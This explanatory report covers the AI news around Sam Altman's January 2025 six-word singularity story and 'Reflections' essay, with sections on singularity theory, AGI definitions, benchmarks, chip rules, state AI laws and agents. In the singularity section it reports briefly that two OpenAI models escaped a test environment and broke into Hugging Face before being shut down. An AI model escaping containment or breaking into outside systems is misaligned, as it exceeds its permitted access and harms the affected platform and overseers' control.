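# Sam Altman's six-word singularity story and "Reflections": the AI news of early January 2025

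## The first full week of January 2025 in AI

Over the first weekend of 2025, Sam Altman, chief executive of the American AI company OpenAI, set off a week of argument about how close the industry was to building machines that match or surpass people. On Saturday 4 January, he posted a six-word story about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to predict or follow. On Sunday, Bloomberg published a long interview with him, and he posted an essay, "Reflections", on his blog, where he wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote two posts about the week, one on the essay and interview and one on the AI news as a whole.

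Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory whose stated mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Most people know it for ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. "Reflections", which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #10* (2025), reports more than 300 million weekly users, up from about 100 million in November 2023. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman that same month and took him back within days. Before OpenAI, he ran Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds start-ups.

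Mowshowitz, a former trader and professional card-game player, writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*. The podcast host Rob Wiblin introduced him as someone who had spent as much time as anyone in the world tracking AI over the previous two years, and who had "strong opinions about almost every aspect of it". Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz* praises the clarity of his summaries. He is not a neutral source, because he thinks advanced AI could end in catastrophe for humanity, and he wrote in a heading of *OpenAI #10* that OpenAI's vision would pose an existential risk.

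### The terms

AGI has no agreed definition, but in plain terms it means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which sets out its mission, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In its report on "Reflections", VentureBeat (2025) quoted a looser phrase from the company, systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Anyone checking Altman's claim has to choose between these definitions. The charter's can, at least in principle, be tested job by job, which is hardly possible with the looser phrase.

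Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. A system that did ordinary office work as well as a typical office worker might come close to the charter's standard and still be nowhere near superintelligence.

Much of the excitement at the turn of the year came from reasoning models. An ordinary language model starts its answer immediately. OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, to work through a problem at length first, trying an approach, checking the result and starting again if the approach fails. This improves results in mathematics and programming but takes more computing time, so a hard question can be far more expensive to answer than a line of chat. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced a stronger successor, o3.

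Altman wrote in "Reflections" that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. Given a task such as repairing a faulty program, an AI agent plans the steps, carries them out with software tools such as a web browser or code editor, and uses the results to decide what to do next.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It is a research problem because developers shape a language model's behaviour through examples and rewards instead of programming it line by line. The rewards can favour something the developers didn't want, such as answers that please the rater over answers that are true.

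### The sequence of events

- Friday 3 January: Stephen McAleer, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that he missed doing research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence".
- Saturday 4 January: Altman posted his six-word story, also on X.
- Sunday 5 January: Bloomberg published its interview and Altman published "Reflections". Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote the same day that the world was not grappling enough with the seriousness of AI, and named politics, markets and people's emotional dependence on one another among the things it would alter.
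- Tuesday 7 January: Mowshowitz published *OpenAI #10: Reflections*.
- Thursday 9 January: Mowshowitz published *AI #98: World Ends With Six Word Story*.
- Monday 13 January: the Biden administration announced new rules on the export of AI chips.

The interview is the older of Sunday's two texts. VentureBeat noted that Altman gave it before OpenAI announced o3, so the public had not yet seen that model's results when he told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive "during this president's term" (Donald Trump's second, which runs to January 2029). The essay marked ChatGPT's second anniversary, about five weeks late. Altman discusses many of the same events in both, especially his dismissal in 2023, and he is much blunter about it in the interview.

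Altman's statements and the posts by McAleer and Achiam seemed to many people to express a shared company position, and VentureBeat found the response on social media split about evenly between believers and scoffers. McKay Wrigley, who runs a company that teaches people to use AI, said that AGI forecasts were out of date and that the question was now when superintelligence would arrive. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of OpenAI, posted a series of examples of o1 falling well short of general intelligence. Ed Zitron, a publicist who writes against the AI industry, told journalists, with an expletive, to stop printing whatever Altman said as if it were true.

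### Mowshowitz's two posts

Mowshowitz fits neither camp. He distrusted Altman on many points but still read "Reflections" as a statement of OpenAI's plan to have agents at work within the year, AGI not long after, and superintelligence soon after that. Zitron complained that the press believed too much, while Mowshowitz asked what everyone else was going to do about the plan. His post quotes the essay and the interview passage by passage and replies to each one. Most of it concerns the board dispute, the departure of senior safety researchers and how little Altman said about danger.

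*AI #98*, the other post, is the issue of Mowshowitz's weekly news series that covered these days, and it took its subtitle from Altman's story. He sorts the news under headings that recur from issue to issue. The first is "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility", where "mundane utility" is his phrase for everyday usefulness, and the second is its opposite. Each heading in the table of contents carries a one-line joke or verdict. Under the headings he quotes posts, papers and press reports and gives his opinion of them. The next issue, *AI #99*, had 26 such headings.

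Mowshowitz wrote in the next issue, *AI #100*, that claims of AGI or something like it arriving within a few years were "increasingly a regular feature" of the week's news.

### Data centres, subscriptions and share prices

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, published an essay on 3 January about a "golden opportunity for American AI". Its best-known figure was the $80 billion that Microsoft planned to spend on AI data centres in its fiscal year 2025, which ended that June. The AI Journal's newsletter issue *How Will OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro Losses Shape its Future?* reported that figure and put all generative AI funding raised in 2024 at $56 billion, less than Microsoft's planned data-centre spending for one year.

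Microsoft kept to its plan. Its capital spending for the fiscal year was about $88 billion, though that includes more than AI data centres. On 21 January OpenAI and its partners announced a larger project, Stargate, to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years.

That week, Altman said OpenAI was losing money on ChatGPT Pro, the $200-a-month subscription it had introduced in December, because people used it much more than the company had expected. Subscribers pay a flat fee, but OpenAI's computing costs rise with every long calculation a reasoning model performs. The people most willing to pay $200 are also the ones with the most hard questions, so the high price may attract the customers who are most expensive to serve.

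OpenAI's loss on the Pro plan was small beside its total losses, which passed $10 billion in a single quarter in the autumn of 2025. Its revenue also grew quickly. The programmer Simon Willison, citing the Financial Times, wrote on his blog that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) was above $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The Pro episode was an early example of heavy use reducing profit, but it was poor evidence that people would not pay for AI.

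Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, was reportedly raising $2 billion that week at a $60 billion valuation, according to Transformer, a weekly briefing on AI policy and industry. The round closed in March at $3.5 billion and a $61.5 billion valuation. By July 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed that valuation, reaching $65 billion according to the figures Willison collected.

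Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies train their models on, presented new models for agents at the CES trade fair in Las Vegas, along with "world models", which simulate physical surroundings and are meant to help train robots. It also showed Digits, a desktop machine for running AI models. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Weekly Top Picks #93* gave its price as $3,000. Nvidia began selling it in October 2025 as the DGX Spark, for about $1,000 more.

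### California tries again

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut their models down. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53 in the first full week of January. The new bill was still little more than a statement that the legislature intended to pass safeguards for frontier models, the most advanced ones of their day. It left room for the findings of an expert group that Newsom had set up when he vetoed SB 1047. Transformer took the bill as confirmation that Wiener was preparing to try again.

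Over the following months, Wiener added transparency requirements to the placeholder bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law took effect at the start of 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and let employees report such risks freely. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The law does not include SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Wiener got it passed by requiring companies to disclose and follow their own safety plans instead of holding them to a standard of care, as SB 1047 would have done.

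New York took a similar course. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, announced the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act the same week. His bill called for safety plans and whistleblower protections, but left out SB 1047's shutdown provision and the new government body that bill would have created. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in December 2025. Texas was discussing a much broader bill, which the policy analyst Dean Ball called a "Lovecraftian regulatory nightmare" in a passage Transformer quoted. The legislature cut it down heavily before Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025. Meanwhile, OpenAI was tripling its 12-person policy team in Washington.

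Bores's bill defined the harm it targeted in terms of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and damage in the billions of dollars. A much smaller case was in the news that week. Police said the soldier suspected of blowing up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas on New Year's Day had used ChatGPT to help plan it. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him information already public on the internet, along with warnings. *AI #99* sided with OpenAI, rejecting the idea that the explosion was ChatGPT's fault.

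### The chip rules and their withdrawal

The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in its last days the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. Inside AI Policy, a trade publication, had leaked a draft of the rule during the week, and Transformer summarised it. The draft sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies in the first could buy chips largely as before, while China, Russia and other adversaries in the third remained shut out. The second tier was new, and placed a large middle group of countries under strict controls on both chips and model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run a model. The rule covered only the most advanced models, with thresholds that would rise each year to keep pace with the field. It also pressed companies to secure their data centres to standards such as FedRAMP High,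 the American government's strictest level for cloud services that hold unclassified data.

Technology companies objected that countries in the middle tier would buy Chinese chips instead. Transformer said the argument made little sense. In *AI #99*, Mowshowitz described the final rule as a real attempt to keep China from getting the computing power it needed, and pointed out that Trump, who was about to take office, could undo it.

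Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI in his first days as president but at first left the chip rule in place, as Mowshowitz noted at the time. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The department argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and soured relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. That week Trump was in the Gulf, where his administration negotiated chip sales directly with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which Biden's rule had placed in the middle tier.

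## The six-word story and what "singularity" meant

Altman wrote in a post on 4 January that he had always wanted to write a six-word story. His story was "near the singularity; unclear which side". A few minutes later he explained that it was meant to be about either the simulation hypothesis (the idea that people live inside a computer simulation) or "the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment in the takeoff actually happens". He added that he liked how the story worked in many other ways too.

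Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman rings in 2025 with cryptic, concerning tweet* (2025) printed both messages and treated them as a warning. It defined the singularity as the point where technology slips out of human control, "potentially wreaking havoc on human civilization", and most of the alarm came from that definition. In his six words, Altman mentioned neither disaster nor loss of control, only a position relative to the singularity and the difficulty of knowing it.

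Mowshowitz borrowed the story for the subtitle of his weekly issue. He also wrote in *OpenAI #10* that OpenAI's habit of releasing AI in small steps led too many people to "not notice what is happening in front of them", and compared it to boiling a frog.

### Where the idea came from

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could therefore design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the name "singularity" in a 1993 essay. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no ordinary value, for instance because it goes to infinity. Vinge thought forecasting would break down in a similar way once greater-than-human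 minds drove progress, and he said he would be surprised if that happened before 2005 or after 2030. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) takes two conditions from Vinge's definition, that machine intelligence must exceed human intelligence and that it must improve itself repeatedly.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes Kurzweil's singularity as an unmistakable break. But Kurzweil based his forecasts on exponential trends, such as the falling price of computing, and exponential curves have no breaks.

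Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would take days or months, and a slow one years or decades. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) instead applies the word to the moment when AI begins to improve itself. Altman did not specify whether his "critical moment in the takeoff" was that starting point or some later point of no return.

### The simulation reading

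The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known argument about simulation in 2003. He assumed that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could run detailed simulations of its ancestors, containing conscious people who cannot tell that they are simulated. He concluded that at least one of three things must then be true: almost no civilisations reach that stage, almost none of those that do run many such simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is living in one. The third would follow if simulated histories far outnumbered real ones. If only one civilisation in a thousand ran ancestor simulations, but each of those ran a million, there would be about a thousand simulated histories for every real one. Bostrom did not claim that the third possibility was true.

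The simulation argument would explain "unclear which side" in Altman's story. A civilisation able to simulate this one would presumably have been through its own singularity already, so people inside the simulation might be approaching an event that happened long ago in the world running the computer. Progress in AI bears on this only indirectly, by making it a little less likely that every civilisation fails before it can run such a simulation. Altman's later remarks about the singularity were about takeoff.

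### The takeoff reading, with two curves

People can recognise the critical moment only if there is one, and whether there is one depends on how AI's abilities grow. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that someone could measure AI capability as a single quantity, which is 1 today (t = 0). It could grow exponentially, as e^(t/10), or hyperbolically, as 1/(1 − t/10).

Both paths start growing at a rate of 10% per unit of time. On the exponential path the rate stays at 10%, so capability doubles every 6.9 units. On the hyperbolic path the rate rises in proportion to capability, so it reaches 20% once capability has doubled. The hyperbolic path is about the simplest mathematical model of recursive self-improvement, in which better AI does faster research. The first doubling takes 5 units of time, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings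 therefore occur before t = 10, where the curve goes to infinity.

| Time | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 2% |
| t = 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 21% |
| t = 9 | 2.46 | 10.00 | 307% |

An observer whose measurements may be off by 5% cannot tell the paths apart at t = 2. The gap at t = 5 is large enough to distinguish them only if the observer already knows both formulas. Real observers have to estimate the starting level and the growth rate from the same data. An exponential curve that starts 3% lower and grows at about 14% stays within 3% of the hyperbolic curve until t = 5. So halfway to the singularity, the measurements still fit a curve that has no singularity.

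By t = 9 nobody could confuse the two paths. "Impossibility" is therefore too strong a word for the hyperbolic path, because the uncertainty does clear up, though with little time left. The exponential path has no critical moment, so "Which side?" has no answer there. Its curve has the same shape everywhere. If you call the level at any later point 1, the future from there looks just as it did from the start.

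The example is simplified. Nothing real becomes infinite. Shortages of chips and electricity, or the slowness of physical experiments, would slow hyperbolic growth well before t = 10. Growth could also change from one kind to the other partway, for example when AI takes over a stage of research that people used to do, and no one could predict that change from early measurements. There is also no single scale of AI capability accurate to 5%.

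### Altman's later answers

By June 2025 Altman seemed to have decided which side of the singularity he was on. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole, and nothing that crosses it can get back out. According to general relativity, someone falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special while crossing it, so the image suits a critical moment that passes unnoticed.

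Most of the essay, however, describes a path with no such moment. Altman wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit", and that progress looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is "one smooth curve". This fits the exponential path, which has no obvious place for an event horizon.

Altman offered modest evidence that takeoff had started. He wrote that scientists were reporting that AI made them two or three times more productive, and that existing tools would help researchers build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and conceded that it differed from an AI system rewriting its own code without human help. Kahn placed him in the slow-takeoff camp, or at least the "slowish" one. Kahn also reported that some readers wondered what new development had prompted the essay, while others accused Altman of shameless hype.

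Altman's forecast in the essay that 2026 would bring systems that could produce new insights held up well. By early December of that year, unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic had found mathematical weaknesses in existing encryption, according to 凤凰网's Chinese article *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026).

Altman went further in an interview that the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July 2026, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity" and "This is the moment." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI could now improve itself, but that was the broadcaster's wording. The interview came out days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

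Other industry leaders were using similar language. Musk wrote that "We are in the Singularity", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had told an audience in May that they were standing in its foothills. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers "the AI exponential". Taken literally, that phrase describes a curve with no special moment.

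In a podcast that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz released on 6 December 2026, Altman said people in San Francisco were right to think "we are on the eve of the singularity". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* that Altman also called for common limits on how fast AI can improve itself. In the same conversation, he asked how people were supposed to "live through the singularity". In 凤凰网's edited translation, he also says the oddest part of living through it so far has been how strange time feels.

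These statements conflict if they are read as dates. The singularity cannot have arrived in July and still be ahead in December, and in the December interview alone Altman spoke of it both ways. The physics of black holes partly resolves the conflict, because anything that falls into one crosses the event horizon before it reaches the singularity. "Past the event horizon" in 2025 and "on the eve" in 2026 could both be true, but the July remark would still be inconsistent with them. More probably, he uses the word loosely, for a period of years with no clear start or end. That would fit the gradual picture in his essay, but it would also make "near", "past", "in" and "on the eve of" nearly interchangeable. The six-word story was the most careful of the four statements, since Altman acknowledged the uncertainty in it.

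### Thresholds and self-improvement

Critics complained that nobody could check such claims. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, observed that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has entered the singularity* (2026) pointed out that neither Altman nor Hassabis had named one. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Gary Marcus said the chief executives making these claims don't deserve to be taken seriously because "none of them has actually defined what they mean". He also doubted that later generations would ever think of a "single magic moment" as the singularity. *The Gentle Singularity* takes a similar view, but Marcus thinks people can still switch AI off if they want to and that no such moment will come this decade.

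One critic, Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, as well as escape control. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still working on a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

Tom's Hardware proposed an economic test based on the idea that capability per unit of computing should climb steeply in an intelligence explosion. It argued that OpenAI's accounts showed the opposite, because the cost of running its models rose fourfold in 2025 and its adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33%. The test is sensible, but those figures can't settle it, because a company's total bill also rises when more people use its models or ask harder questions, even if each answer of a given quality gets cheaper. There is some evidence of falling costs in the same article,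 which reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, matched the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a security test when allowed three attempts, at a lower cost per run.

Riemer and Peter made the main technical objection, which is that a language model's weights stay fixed after training, while people use it. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. Making a smarter model requires another training run, with new data that people have curated, tens of thousands of chips and a lot of energy. Riemer and Peter accept that models now generate training data and write code for the software around them, but only as part of work that people start. They also reject the idea of AI "surpassing" human intelligence, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

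The best reply is that Good's argument requires a machine to design a better successor, not to change itself. A model with fixed weights would be enough if it could do the research that produces the next model. It would have to beat people only at improving AI, not at everything.

Kahn describes a 2025 experiment that shows a limited version of this. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, and a team from the Japanese company Sakana AI built a coding agent called the Darwin Gödel Machine. The agent examined records of its performance, proposed one change to its program, made the change and was tested again. It kept an archive of working versions, including some that scored worse than the versions they were based on, so it could return to them if a promising line of changes stopped producing improvements. After 80 generations, its score on SWE-bench, a common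 programming benchmark, had risen from 20% to 50%. The agent improved only the program around its language model, not the model itself, so this is the partial self-improvement that Riemer and Peter already accept.

Axios reported in August 2026 that parts of the full loop were beginning to emerge, but that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Even a small human share can hold back growth. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, research would go only ten times faster, however capable the AI became. For growth to keep accelerating as it does on the hyperbolic path, the human share would have to keep shrinking. Sanders writes that limits on computing power and energy, along with the complexity of the real world, lead many researchers to doubt that a fast takeoff is close.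 By Good's and Vinge's standard, Altman was wrong to say in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived. "On the eve" is easier to defend, but only if people's part in the research is about to shrink quickly.

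## The claim to know how to build AGI

Altman made his three biggest claims in two short paragraphs near the end of "Reflections". He wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He believed the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and "materially change" what companies produced. He also wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence.

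Only the prediction about agents has a date, and Altman hedged it heavily. Because he wrote "may", he would not strictly have been wrong even if no agent had done any work all year. With "first", a few agents at a few companies would be enough, and the quotation marks around "join the workforce" leave open whether an agent has to do a whole job or only help with one. Only the word "materially" implies that the result must be visible. Setting aside the "may", a fair test is whether agents noticeably changed what ordinary companies produced that year.

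Altman's claim about AGI is that OpenAI knows how to build it, and he sets no deadline. The claim would be false if OpenAI followed its method for years and got stuck, or turned out to need an important idea it lacked in January 2025. The sentence about superintelligence describes a change of aim, which OpenAI could make true simply by starting work. The closest Altman came to a forecast about superintelligence was that "in the next few years, everyone will see what we see". His text does not mention the short interval between AGI and superintelligence that Mowshowitz read into it.

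### Which AGI?

The phrase "as we have traditionally understood it" suggests a settled definition, but OpenAI never had one. Its charter sets a high standard, requiring AGI to outperform people at most "economically valuable work". Much of that work is physical, such as nursing, cooking and building, so software alone might not meet the standard however clever it became. The charter also requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", which rules out a system that needs a person to check every step.

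Altman gave Bloomberg a much lower standard. Keegan (2025) reports in *Altman: Artificial general intelligence will arrive during Trump's time* that he admitted he had no "deep, precise answers" about how capable or independent an AGI must be. But he thought many people would call an AI "AGI-ish" if a company could hire it as a remote worker and it did the job of "a great software engineer". This standard covers one occupation, which is done entirely at a computer and is the one in which AI was improving fastest.

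He told Bloomberg that AGI had "become a very sloppy term". He preferred OpenAI's scale of five levels, which runs from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. *Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold*, from PYMNTS, quotes him as saying that some people would call each of the five levels AGI. Time reported that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI financially, as a system that could generate the maximum profits due to the earliest investors, which were then $100 billion.

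Altman's forecast that AGI would probably arrive by January 2029 was bold under the charter's definition but fairly cautious under the remote software engineer definition. In the same interview he admitted that an earlier date, 2025, had been "totally random", as NDTV's *Be Wary of Sam Altman's AI Doublespeak* pointed out. For comparison, Time cited a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, who collectively put the chance of AI outperforming people at most tasks by 2027 at 10%.

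### Why OpenAI was confident

In the essay, Altman gave no argument for his confidence. He came closest when he wrote that OpenAI had moved to a new "paradigm of models that can do complex reasoning". The case for that paradigm depends on two ways of using computing power to get better answers.

One is reinforcement learning. Developers give a model problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or coding exercises. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and training adjusts its weights to make the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Over many rounds, the model picks up useful habits that no one wrote down for it, such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach. The method works best when answers can be checked easily and reliably, so it is much harder to apply to a business strategy or a novel.

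The other is to spend more computation on each answer, through a longer chain of reasoning or many separate attempts. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt. Its chance of being right at least once is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, in six attempts and close to 100% in a thousand. The system still has to pick out the right answer, for example by taking the most common one or by using another model to score the attempts. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it reported that the model solved 74% of the problems on a competition mathematics exam with one attempt each, 83% when it used the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring model chose among 1,000. GPT-4o, which did not reason this way, solved 12%.

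OpenAI then announced o3's results on two tests designed to be hard for AI. One was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the software engineer François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy. Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, tested o3 and published the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). According to the report, OpenAI's best models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. On 100 puzzles that were not public, o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

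ARC Prize later estimated that the larger run, which scored the extra 12 points, cost $4,560 per puzzle, compared with $26 for the smaller one. It had paid people about $5 per puzzle. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize did not test a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. In ARC Prize's tests, it scored 53% at its medium setting and less than 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

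o3 scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems built by the research institute Epoch AI, while the previous best was 2.0% (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). A month after the announcement, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had the solutions to all but a 50-problem holdout set that was still being finished. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems, according to a comment by an Epoch employee in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed the score but couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. When Epoch tested the released o3 in April, it scored about 10%, on a somewhat different set of problems and probably with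 less computation per answer.

So the December scores overstated what customers would soon be able to use. They were still good evidence that reasoning models had opened a new route to progress, because even 10% was five times the old record, but they were weaker evidence that this route led to AGI. Chollet called o3 a breakthrough but did not think it was AGI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. He proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

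### The sceptics

Gary Marcus disputed the claim, quoted by Time, that AGI was "basically a solved problem". He has long argued that language models make things up and handle situations unlike their training data poorly, and that nobody has a reliable fix for either fault. If he is right, OpenAI did not know how to build AGI, however good its test scores were. A few days before "Reflections", he publicly bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and following the plot of a new film.

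Reliability matters for agents because errors can accumulate over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without an error only 37% of the time. The best reply to Marcus is that errors need not accumulate, because agents can correct them. A coding agent can run its program, see that it fails and repair it, and human workers correct their mistakes too. Under the charter, AI only has to outperform people, so it can still make some silly errors. This reply is strong for software but weaker for work in which a mistake stays hidden until a customer or a court finds it.

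Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who studies AI, disputed the evidence itself. In *Sam Altman's Fever Dream* (2025), they argued that nobody had shown that ARC-AGI measures anything beyond skill at ARC-AGI puzzles. A test of general intelligence has what researchers call construct validity only if its scores correlate with general intelligence. OpenAI had trained on examples of the puzzles, and Bender argued that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. They also objected to Altman's phrase "as we get closer to AGI", which assumes that AGI is real and that OpenAI is approaching it. They mocked him for treating ChatGPT's user growth as a sign of good research, when Bender considered it a sign of marketing.

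The objection about training examples has a reasonable answer. The hidden puzzles use rules that do not appear in the public ones, so practice teaches the format but not the solutions. The objection about construct validity holds, and Chollet largely agreed with it when he wrote that passing ARC-AGI "does not equate to achieving AGI". The best reply would be evidence from paid work, where success means meeting a customer's needs, but that evidence did not exist in January 2025.

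Vague posts by OpenAI staff fed rumours that the company had secretly built AGI, and the writer Gwern Branwen suggested that its newest models might be close to automating AI research. On 20 January, Altman wrote that "twitter hype is out of control again", that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month, and that people should cut their expectations "100x" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*). Three days earlier, Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, had written that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain". Altman's post does not contradict his essay, since a company can know how to build something it has not built. Brown's remark is harder to reconcile with the essay, unless AGI did not depend on solving those problems.

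### Agents at work in 2025

OpenAI released Operator, its first agent for general use, on 23 January 2025. It looked at images of a web page and used a mouse and keyboard to order groceries or fill in forms, handing control back to the user for passwords and payments. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, the model behind it succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 72% for people. Only ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States could use it at first. OpenAI replaced Operator with a new agent inside ChatGPT in July and shut Operator down at the end of August.

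In the best-known controlled experiment of the year, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), AI slowed programmers down. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for years, took 246 real tasks from those projects, and decided at random whether the programmer could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The sample was small and the programmers already knew their own code well, so the result does not carry over to programmers in general. But the gap between their estimates and the measured times is a good reason to distrust anyone's impression of how much AI is helping.

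METR, the research organisation behind the experiment, ran another round from August 2025 with newer tools. Programmers from the original group now took about 18% less time with AI, although the margin of error included no effect. METR suspected the true gain was larger, because many participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

*AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking*, a field study by the economist Suproteem Sarkar (2025), found a bigger change at the level of companies. After the coding tool Cursor made its agent the default, organisations merged 39% more code changes into their software than the trend among comparable organisations would have predicted. A merged change can be large or trivial, so this does not mean they produced 39% more useful software. It does suggest that agents were changing how much code some companies produced before the end of the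 year.

Outside programming, agents did badly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested them on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video, which had taken professionals an average of about 29 hours. Human judges assessed whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent passed on six projects, or 2.5%. In a McKinsey survey of about 2,000 people at companies around the world that summer, 23% said their organisation was expanding its use of agents somewhere in the business, but no more than 10% said so for any single business function.

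The prediction was therefore partly right for software and mostly wrong for other companies. Experts also came to expect AGI later. Wiblin (2026) recalls that the first reasoning models led many people to expect AGI soon, but that in the second half of 2025 forecasts moved to later dates than before those models appeared. Mowshowitz modestly lengthened his own estimates after OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, though he thought progress was on trend, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom, and Why China is Refusing H20s*. The same month, Altman told CNBC that he no longer found the word AGI very useful, in an interview covered by Newsio (2025).

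### Agents at work in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI reorganised its own work around agents. Altman said in July that it had shut down its video generator, Sora, because coding agents mattered more, 凤凰网 reported. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that by September, for the first time at the company, other models had played a significant part in supervising the training of its newest one, GPT-6 Astra.

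Neither change measures how much more the company produced, and a count of code would not measure it either. If agents let each engineer write ten times as much code, progress would not be ten times as fast, because agents can write long programs where short ones would do, and people still have to decide what is worth building.

OpenAI also wanted agents to do professional work in other companies. At Astra's launch, it showed the model formatting a legal contract and said the model could lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. Fried cautioned that nobody yet knew how well Astra would avoid serious errors on such tasks in practice.

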